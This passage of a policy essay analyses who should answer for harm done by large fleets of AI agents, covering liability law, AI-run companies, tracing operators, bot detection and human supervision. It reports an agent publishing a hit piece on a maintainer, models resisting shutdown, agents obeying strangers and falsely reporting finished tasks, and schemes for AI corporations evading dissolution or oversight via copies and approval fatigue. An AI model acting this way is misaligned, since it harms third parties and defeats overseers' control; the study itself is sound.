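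Supporters of moving liability away from the user can point to self-driving cars. A policy brief by the European think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison fits a householder with one agent better than the operator of a fleet. A passenger only chooses a destination, while the operator writes the instructions and decides how many agents to run. If a rule released the operator from all liability, the person best placed to run fewer agents would lose the incentive to do so.

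Victims could also get money by means other than liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and with a no-fault compensation scheme. If providers paid a fifth of a cent per action into a fund, it could compensate even victims who never learn whose agent harmed them.

### The European Union's two directives

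The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims depend on national law.

A new Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

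The directive offers less protection against the hypothetical fleet's errors than its reputation suggests. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim against the provider, but a company whose accounting records were deleted could not. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a misdirected payment, and it covers a false accusation only if the victim suffers a medically recognised psychological injury. Even the owner of the photographs would have to prove that the agent was defective, and an agent that errs once in 100,000 actions may well be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

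The AI Act works through regulators instead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from companies that supply general-purpose models and to fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who is concerned about the gaps left by the withdrawn directive. The critics have the better argument on compensation, because a fine may make a provider more careful but none of it goes to the victim of a misdirected payment, who is left with a negligence claim against the operator.

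### Several providers and open-weight models

An operator can weaken all of these duties by splitting the fleet among several providers. If there are ten, each provider sees only 500 agents, which together commit one harmful act a day, and none can see the operator's other nine accounts. When one provider suspends its 500 agents, the operator moves them to another. Providers could share a list of suspended customers, but then one provider's mistake would shut a customer out of all ten.

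Even an operator who isn't trying to hide may be hard to spot. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), most companies that sell agents get their models from another company or adapt an open-source one. A model company whose customer is the agent seller may not be able to tell whether the requests come from 5,000 people or one.

Holding someone other than the operator accountable is harder still with open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. A small model on a few rented machines could probably take twelve short actions a second. The cloud company that rents out the machines knows who is paying and can switch them off, but it doesn't normally check what its customers' software is doing. If the operator buys the machines, there is no cloud company involved. Axios' *Making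 companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and it harms another company, but there is no general answer yet.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs the model liable. If Google runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google pays, and a person who runs DeepSeek at home pays too. This would stop large companies from using open models to escape liability. But the person at home might be the operator of the hypothetical fleet, in which case the rule would still rely on the same $100,000.

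Making the developer pay would not work the same way for an open model as for a hosted one. The developer of an open model cannot charge for each action or suspend anyone, so its only sure way to avoid paying would be to stop publishing its models. That would deprive every honest user of its future models, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

Duties on platforms would still apply if operators switched to open models, because an agent has to act somewhere, and a forum can slow down, question or remove an account whatever model it runs on. However, a forum would still have difficulty telling a disguised fleet of agents from a crowd of separate people.

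### The algorithmic corporation

Because money and identity are scattered across a swarm of agents, Arbel and colleagues propose to gather both in an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities when forming it, and a public record would show every later change of ownership.

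It would work like this:

1. The government issues the company a digital certificate, using the same kind of cryptography that protects bank transfers.
2. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI that acts as manager.
3. The manager can grant narrower permissions to other agents, for example to buy supplies up to a certain price.
4. Any act meant to have legal effect for the company, such as signing a contract or selling an asset, must carry the certificate. Without it, the law treats the company as having done nothing.
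5. If the company does harm, a court can take its money or its computing power to pay the victim. The owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in such a company to police one another. Nearly any goal requires resources, above all computing power, and AIs would hold those resources through their A-corps. A sub-agent that breaks the law or wastes money leaves the managing AI with less for its own goals, so the manager has reason to keep permissions narrow, audit the other agents and test new ones before trusting them. Companies whose managers do this badly will lose their assets and fail. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The employee is the person best able to prevent the harm, and the law holds the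 employee liable, but not necessarily Walmart's shareholders.

The A-corp is appealing because a managing AI might be able to read a million actions a day, which no person can. But an operator can put one AI in charge of the others without forming a company. The A-corp adds the penalty, which works only if the managing AI changes its behaviour to avoid losing assets. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which real language models respond to changing legal incentives. This is some evidence that a model can weigh a penalty when it is shown one. It is weaker evidence that an agent would notice the legal risk by itself after weeks of work on a task.

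The certificate also misses many harms. Of the hypothetical fleet's three kinds of error, only the misdirected payment needs a certificate. An agent can post a false accusation or delete a file without one, and the victim would have no certificate linking the act to a company. Platforms could close this gap by refusing agents without certificates. That is one reason Arbel and colleagues want the law to require registration, at least in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

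Hadfield and colleagues are undecided about legal personhood for agents. They acknowledge that businesses may be reluctant to deal with an agent they cannot sue, but say existing tort, property and company law may be enough. They also worry that people would escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Simon Chesterman makes the same point about a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages. Holding the car liable would achieve nothing if it had no assets.

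### The Delaware proposal

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may test a version of the idea. In July 2026, its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed the artificial intelligence company (AIC) with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, a company that turns laws into instructions for AI systems. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that banning AI-run businesses would fail and drive them offshore.

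An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily affairs and keep a log. The company would have a single member, who must keep it adequately capitalised. That member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to provide the capital, or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, which would exclude banking. A committee including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

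The protection victims get depends almost entirely on what counts as adequate capital. If the committee required enough to cover a year of the hypothetical fleet's expected harm, the operator would need $730,000 and could not take part. If it accepted $10,000, that would cover five days of expected harm, and victims could not claim the operator's other $90,000. A requirement set too low could therefore leave victims worse off than they would be with no AIC.

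In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, raises this sort of problem as a worry about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might do. Delaware would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

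The member can be "a person or an entity", so the owner on record might be another company. The owners of an A-corp, by contrast, must be identifiable humans. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that, under the draft, many of the records AICs give to regulators would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. This is awkward because the trial is mainly supposed to produce evidence.

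Markovic reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but as of 19 November nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Lawmakers expect to consider it in January 2027. In October, Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that a congressional oversight committee had questioned the state's work on the draft.

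### The Argentine bill

Argentina's government has proposed going further. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. President Javier Milei wrote in the *Financial Times* that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required" (quoted in Stevens, 2026, *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?*). Congress was still considering the bill in late August.

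Under the bill, an automated company must declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its own assets for harm its agents cause. Arbel and colleagues approve of the liability rule but think victims will often be unable to tell which company's agent harmed them, because the bill has no digital certificates, no registry of the kind the researchers want, and no requirement to disclose owners.

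The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan, arguing that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under legally traceable names. This is a decent defence of the A-corp, but it does little to support the Argentine bill, which would grant corporate personhood without keeping a list of who holds it.

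### Companies that copy themselves

In a December 2026 paper that Markovic summarises, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue against all such companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. A human manager who considers breaking the law has to consider prison as well as a fine. An M-corp faces at worst a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

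Dissolution may not stop it either, because software can copy itself. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group floods the courts with challenges, moves the company's assets to sister companies and founds new companies to hold them. This is a Sybil attack in which every false identity is a real company with the right to sue. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a simpler version, in which one corporation sets up another to carry out an illegal task and then cease to exist.

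The usual answer is that the state can always dissolve a company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats this power as an existing off-switch for any AI that acts through a corporation. This is a good answer for one company with assets in one country, but against thousands of companies it works only if officials can find them all and close them faster than the group can replace them.

An operator can save money by splitting a fleet among many companies, even without escaping all liability. Suppose the hypothetical operator puts the whole $100,000 into one company with 5,000 agents. Paying the first 500 victims in full uses up the money. If the operator instead founds 5,000 companies with one agent and $20 each, a victim can claim only the $20 in the company that did the harm. About 2,590 of the companies would do harm at least once in a year, so victims would collect roughly $52,000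 and the operator would keep the other $48,000. A registration fee of $10 per company would cancel that gain, as would a rule making companies with the same owner pay one another's debts.

Arbel and colleagues have a particular reason to want such rules. They discuss experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models resisted shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. They say the A-corp can govern such agents as long as all the copies are inside the same company. If the copies are in different companies, seizing one company's assets may do little to deter the copies in the others. To answer Hoel and Aguirre, Arbel and colleagues would need to show that their register can keep copies together, or at least reveal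 when companies belong together, including companies formed abroad.

Hoel and Aguirre would also need to show that AI-run companies could evade existing legal remedies even when the law requires identified owners and real capital. Human criminals already move money between shell companies, and courts can freeze assets or hold the owners liable when they find fraud. The Marshall Islands, their example, do recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely through software, but Blycha and colleagues point out that the places that recognise such organisations still require registration and some human input.

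Hoel and Aguirre would require every company that is chartered or does business in a jurisdiction to have a responsible person whom the authorities can identify. That person must truly control the company and answer for its conduct. Hoel and Aguirre would also create a national registry of agents, put more liability on developers whose agents' reasoning humans cannot read, and use international rules against money laundering to cut M-corps off from banks. The hypothetical fleet could easily meet the main requirement because its operator is already that person, so the requirement would only prevent the operator from using a company to avoid responsibility.

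They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. People have long sold that service. In 1998 a review for the British government found that the 575 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships between them. A rule that requires only a name on a form would lead to more directors of that kind. A regulator could require the named person to show that they can stop the company's agents, and could limit how many companies one person may answer for. Someone paid to sign the form might still pass such a test if the operator temporarily gave them the ability to shut the agents down.

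## Can the person behind a fleet be found?

Supporters of ordinary liability expect courts to find an operator when a case is worth bringing, because courts can demand records of payments and accounts. Supporters of registration doubt that those records will exist. Which side is right depends on two tasks, and an investigator can succeed at either one and fail at the other. Tracing means identifying the person responsible for a harmful act. Linking means showing that many accounts have the same owner, even if the owner is unknown.

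Tracing agents to their operator is easy when the operator helps. For example, OpenAI told Hugging Face within five days that the agents in the July 2026 break-in were its own. An operator who expects to be sued has less reason to help.

### The agent MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the agent was answering a request for a minor speed improvement that the project had marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then researched Shambaugh, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and gatekeeping, and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected change. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

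Nobody knew whose agent it was. With a reader's help, Shambaugh reconstructed its activity on GitHub. His series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a continuous run of 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Such a schedule is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who started the software.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They could post to the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled it. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and said they had supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

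Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are well-informed guesses, but a court would want stronger evidence. The operator acted deliberately if they ordered the post, but was at most careless if they ignored the agent. The operator had the logs that could show which happened.

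The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, in a virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between several providers' models. The Shamblog reports that, according to the operator, this meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider looking for misconduct might have seen a few harmless coding requests and nothing of the attack. But using several providers may have made the operator easier to trace, because each provider that charged for its model probably has a billing record, and a court might need only one of them. GitHub also had the agent's account and could see everything it did there.

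A court order might therefore have revealed the operator's name, but Shambaugh didn't have one. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, and the AI Incident Database's *mj rathbun* page lists the deployer as unknown. The harm ended when the agent stopped working on GitHub after he asked the operator to shut it down, but he still had no one he could sue.

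Shambaugh was also an unusually capable victim. He recognised the author as an AI agent, knew how OpenClaw worked, and had hours to spend on a reply the same day. Few people falsely accused by a fleet of 5,000 agents could do as much, and each would have to start from scratch unless someone had already linked the agents.

### Michael Smith's streaming fraud

Prosecutors found Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, even though he hid a much larger operation behind false names. He used simple automated programs, not AI agents, to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, which pay royalties from a shared pool according to how often listeners play each song. From 2018 he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, enough that no single song needed a suspicious number of plays.

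The indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024) cites an email that Smith sent himself on 20 October 2017, describing the size of his operation. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services and ran 20 streaming accounts on each, for a total of 1,040. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays, about two-thirds of the hypothetical fleet's million daily actions. At half a cent per play, Smith expected $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

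The accounts were under false names, but Smith still left ordinary business records. Prosecutors cite his emails to the people he asked to register accounts and a contract with the head of an AI music company. They also describe a payment service that issued him debit cards for dozens of invented employees. Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved $1.3 million in royalties through a company bank account to fund those cards.

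The royalties led to Smith more directly than any of this, because he owned the songs and the money had to reach a real person even if the listeners were fictitious. The companies involved had known his name for years. A distributor warned him about suspicious plays in March 2018 and again that October, and a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied it each time. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes royalties to songwriters, halted his payments in March or April 2023, five years after the first warning. It took that long because it was hard to prove that the listeners were fake and that Smith was behind them.

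On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith also agreed to give back $8 million. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. The guilty plea covers one count, so some details in the indictment remain allegations.

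Supporters of liability can fairly cite this case against the claim that a disguised fleet is untraceable. It is weaker evidence of how often investigators succeed, because Cooke calls it the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, and nobody has counted the fraudsters who were never charged. Tracing an operator this way also depends on someone being paid. An operator who uses 5,000 false people to collect sign-up bonuses has to receive the money somewhere, but one who uses them to swing a vote or ruin a reputation may receive nothing. MJ Rathbun's post, for example, brought its operator no obvious income.

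### How well detectors find coordinated accounts

When no payments can be traced to the operator, a platform has to find the fleet by how its accounts look and behave. A University of Zurich research team unintentionally tested this between November 2024 and March 2025, when it ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the resulting comments. The researchers told the forum's moderators only on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

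In a draft paper they later withdrew, the researchers wrote that no forum user had raised the concern that AI might be writing the comments. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected many of the accounts. Both statements can be true because Reddit can see how accounts connect to its servers and its users cannot. A platform's own records are therefore a better way to detect such accounts than readers' suspicions, although we can't calculate an error rate from "many". By the end, all of the accounts had been linked and Reddit had banned them. They had been publicly traced to the university but not to the individual researchers, who stayed anonymous.

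Controlled tests confirm that people are bad at telling AI models from humans. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI model, then decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges chose it over the real human 73% of the time.

Software does better at recognising AI-written text. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI versions of them. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. But many honest people now write with AI, so correctly identifying a post as AI-written does not show that an agent sent it, let alone that the agent belongs to a fleet.

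Methods for finding coordination mostly look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, as earlier botnets did by repeating a script. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken these methods because one operator can give thousands of personas different voices and habits. The measurements so far support the direction of this argument. Shangbin Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that using a language model to disguise bot accounts cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. In 2025, BotSim's designers reported that detectors that worked on older bots did worse on their simulated network of bots built on language models.

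Real fleets have tended to be found through mistakes. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found 1,140 accounts on Twitter, now X, that appeared to belong to one botnet using ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's standard refusals. Neither a leading bot detector nor the text detectors they tried could reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones. Detectors and models have both improved since then. The known cases still leave out fleets whose operators make no such mistake.

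AI providers can sometimes link accounts that social media platforms cannot. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a customer had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X, apparently for several paying clients. The personas looked like unrelated people to other users, but Anthropic could see that one operation directed them all. It did not publicly name who was behind the operation and said it had not confirmed a suspected link to a state.

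Similar behaviour can also wrongly suggest that agents share an owner. On Moltbook, for example, agents with different owners changed their behaviour at the same time when the site changed a hard limit. A detector that looks for synchrony could wrongly flag them as one large fleet. As more people run the same few agent programs with the default settings, honest users' agents will behave increasingly alike.

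### How many innocent accounts a detector flags

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to the hypothetical fleet. A detector judges each account separately and catches 90% of the fleet. The usefulness of its warnings depends on how often it flags innocent accounts.

| Chance of flagging an innocent account | Innocent accounts flagged | Fleet accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
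|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,950 | 4,500 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,995 | 4,500 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 | 4,500 | 82% |

If the first of these detectors were tested on a sample that was half bots, 99% of its flags would be correct. On the platform, only 4% would be, because innocent accounts outnumber the fleet by almost 2,000 to one. Published accuracy figures therefore mean little unless they are reported with the share of bots in the test.

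Schroeder and colleagues consider it inevitable that platforms will mistake real users for bots, and warn that people will falsely accuse one another of being bots to discredit them. The harm from a false flag depends on what the platform does next. Banning everyone the first detector flags would silence nearly 100,000 people to remove 4,500 agents. Asking for a personhood credential instead would take most people a minute or two, though those without one may lose their accounts.

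Comparing accounts with each other makes a large fleet easier to find than a small one, even though it also produces many false links. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion would produce 50,000 false links. But those links would be scattered. An innocent account would have, on average, a hundredth of a false link, while an account in the fleet would have genuine links to thousands of others. If the platform acted only on accounts with at least ten links, it would catch the fleet and almost nobody else.

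This result assumes that errors are independent, and they are not. The platform will link large groups of fans who post about a band at the same moment, campaign members who share a template, and strangers who run the same agent software. Its remaining mistakes would affect whole communities at once, so someone should look at a group before the platform closes it.

An investigation that starts from a known harmful account is much more likely to succeed than a search of the whole platform, because it compares that account with 10 million others instead of comparing every pair. If a test catches 90% of a 5,000-account fleet and wrongly links one pair in a million, it would find 4,500 of the fleet's accounts and about ten innocent ones. One victim's complaint can therefore lead to the rest of a fleet, provided the platform looks for related accounts before it bans the first one.

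### What a false identity costs

Checking identities helps a platform less when an operator can cheaply get identities in other people's names. Smith bought email accounts in bulk and paid people to register them with streaming services. The indictment doesn't give the price of an identity, but it does show how much an account could earn. By Smith's own figures, each made $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month, which could cover the subscription.

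The most common check is a code sent by text message to a phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to pass this check for somebody else. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At those prices, verifying 5,000 accounts would cost about $1,300 with American numbers and $24,650 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute high prices partly to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require identification to buy one. So identity rules can make false accounts much more expensive, though they do not stop the trade.

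There is much less evidence about personhood credentials. In May 2023, cryptocurrency news sites reported that sellers in China were offering accounts verified by World, then called Worldcoin, for as little as $30. The company said it had identified several hundred suspect cases. An asking price from a new black market is a rough guide at best, and World has since changed its system. At $30 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $150,000, which is more than the hypothetical operator owns, but enough for the 2,001 votes that reversed the poll in the earlier example would cost about $60,000. An account as profitable as Smith's would earn back the $30 in ten days.

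Under a per-person limit, one person gets one quota plus as many more as they can afford. The limit still constrains them, because adding a voter at $30 costs over a hundred times as much as at $0.26, and a seller has to give up their own place. But sellers who never meant to use the service lose little. The privacy of personhood credentials also helps the buyer, because a credential gives each service a different pseudonym. One purchase can therefore serve as a new person on 500 services, at six cents each. Periodic checks of the original holder would turn the purchase into a rental and raise its price, but honest users would have to go through them too.

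Experience with Idena, a blockchain project, suggests that the trade can become organised. Idena required everyone to prove they were human by solving puzzles at the same time, which meets one of Douceur's conditions for keeping out false identities. Most participants were real, distinct people, but Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman found in *Compressed to 0* that some organisers paid people to pass the test and kept control of their accounts. The test could establish that 5,000 people had taken it, but not how many people were deciding how to vote.

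Purchased identities also make tracing harder. If an operator acts through an identity bought from someone else, a victim who checks the registry will find the seller's name. An investigator can question the seller, as police question people who lend their bank accounts to criminals, and may learn who paid them. But if each agent used a different seller's identity, the investigator would face the linking problem again and have to find a buyer common to many sellers.

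### Agents that obey other people

Even a perfect record of who owns an agent may not show who caused a particular act. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw agents that used Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Some agents followed instructions from people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, or accepted a false identity as real.

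In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret, then pressed the agent to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup and did so when she approved. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail. Someone who looked only at the record of the agent's actions would have seen the owner's agent damaging the owner's system.

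Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures occur, and did not estimate how often. They gave their agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default and let untrusted people message them, against OpenClaw's advice. Careless operators also ignore such advice, so the conditions are plausible, but the results are a poor guide to how a well-secured fleet would behave.

If an agent can take orders from strangers, tracing a harmful act to it does not prove that its operator wanted the act. It does identify the person who chose the agent's permissions and decided whose orders it would follow. In a negligence claim, leaving 5,000 agents open to strangers' orders may itself be the breach. Whether a stranger gave the order matters a great deal in a fraud prosecution, or when a platform is deciding whether to ban someone for life.

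An operator who blames a stranger should therefore have to produce a log of the instructions the agent received. The agent's own account is not enough, because in several of the cases agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. MJ Rathbun also wrote on GitHub both that it had an operator and that it had deployed itself.

### A test that would settle the question

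The dispute depends on what share of harmful acts by agents can be traced to the right person at a reasonable cost, which nobody has measured. Court cases cannot provide this figure because they include only the operators whom investigators found. Reid and colleagues say that other controls depend on missing infrastructure, including standards for agent identity. A trial could show how much difference such standards would make.

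To test whether investigators can find the person behind a fleet, independent teams would run fleets of known size on cooperating platforms. Participants would have agreed to take part, unlike the members of r/ChangeMyView. Some teams would declare their agents, some would run them carelessly, and some would try to hide. Each fleet would commit a few staged harms. Investigators would start from a single harmful act, with a fixed budget and the records a court could order. They would then repeat the exercise with registration required.

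The organisers would record how often the investigators named the right operator, how long it took and what it cost. They would score linking separately, by the share of the fleet's other accounts that the investigators found and the number of outsiders they wrongly included. The test should include hard cases among the outsiders, such as families who share an internet connection, fan groups, and unrelated people who run the same agent program. The organisers should also let some teams buy identities, under supervision, to find out how the price changes when someone wants thousands instead of one.

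The hypothetical fleet earns $250,000 a year and does $730,000 of harm, so under strict liability an operator who pays every claim loses money once victims trace and sue over more than about 34% of the harmful acts. By that benchmark, if investigators without a registry could trace well over 34% of the harmful acts of both careless and disguised fleets, at a cost that small claims could cover when victims pooled them, mandatory registration would add little. If they traced well under 34% without a registry but more than 34% with one, the case for registering first would be strong. If they traced less than 34% for disguised fleets even with registration, neither liability nor registration would deter those fleets' operators, and platforms would have to rely on limiting what such fleets can do.

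## Can one person supervise thousands of agents, or pay for their harm?

Even if a court can find the operator, that person may be unable to supervise thousands of agents or compensate the people they harm. The two problems are connected because an operator who prevents most of the harm has much less to pay for.

Suppose the operator spends eight hours a day reading the fleet's actions, at ten seconds each. They would read 2,880 of the day's million actions, or 0.29%. If they picked actions at random and recognised every harmful one they read, they would catch one about every 35 days. Reading every action would take 348 full-time reviewers.

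Ten seconds is probably too short to catch an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made an error the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

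Participants' alertness also faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors right after a task in which the tests had exposed an error, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is discouraging for someone whose agents go wrong once in 100,000 actions.

A much larger experiment gave a worse result. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), researchers replaced one such request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding a person to the check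 would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was justifying a product decision, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But actual users approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that many click without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard this "approval fatigue" as a central weakness of asking people to approve each action. Attackers may learn to cause it by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

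Practice with agents may not make people much better at supervising them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who knew Python well fixed more errors, but people who had used agents more did not. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. Better tools may help, as participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026) found when they tried an interface for managing several coding agents at once. It is still unknown whether training in managing people improves supervision of agents. None of these studies gave one person close to 5,000 agents.

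### Automatic checks

An operator can do far better by letting software choose which actions to examine. The filter in the earlier example of provider monitoring catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If the operator ran this filter, it would flag about 1,009 actions a day, which one person could read in under three hours. About nine of those would be harmful, and the benefit depends on whether that person recognises them.

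| Arrangement | Operator's time per day | Harmful acts stopped, out of ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reads a random sample and misses nothing | 8 hours | 0.03 |
| Operator reads what the filter flags and misses nothing | 2.8 hours | 9 |
| Operator reads what the filter flags and recognises 13.6% of harmful acts | 2.8 hours | 1.2 |
| Operator reads what the filter flags and recognises 5% | 2.8 hours | 0.5 |
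| Filter blocks whatever it flags | None | 9 |

Blocking everything the filter flags would also stop about 1,000 harmless actions a day, but that is only 0.1% of the fleet's work, and the operator could spend the three hours releasing the important ones. The filter's many false alarms also matter less here than they would to a provider, because delaying one action does far less harm than suspending a customer.

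The operator also has information that the provider doesn't, so their software can, for example, compare each payment with its invoice. False accusations are harder to catch, because a filter would have to determine whether they are true. A real fleet may therefore fall well short of the 90% in the example.

If it reached 90%, the fleet would commit 365 harmful acts a year and cause $73,000 of harm. The operator could pay for all of it from the $250,000 the fleet earns. Such supervision would help victims more than any change in liability rules.

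### Spending caps and stop switches

A spending cap should apply to the whole fleet as well as to each agent. In the earlier example of a mistaken order, each of 5,000 agents bought a $40 item, so a limit of $50 per agent would have allowed every purchase. A limit of $2,000 a day for the fleet would have stopped the buying after 50 purchases.

Caps and filters work poorly against a failure that affects every agent at once. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of the fleet's actions harmful. The fleet would then do about $1,400 of harm a minute. That would use up the operator's $100,000 in 72 minutes, bankrupting them in their sleep if it happened at night, and would reach $2 million in a day.

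A stop switch that a person must press is therefore not enough. Software could halt all 5,000 agents when, for example, the filter flags 100 actions within an hour. On an ordinary day it flags about 42 an hour, so false alarms would be rare. After the faulty update it would flag over 400 an hour and reach 100 in about 15 minutes. Halting the agents then would limit the harm to roughly $20,000, even if the filter blocked none of the flagged actions. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve the use of agents without a way to limit and revoke their authority.

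Stopping a fleet can also do harm if it interrupts an agent while it is moving somebody's money or files, so the operator needs to decide in advance which tasks agents may finish before shutting down.

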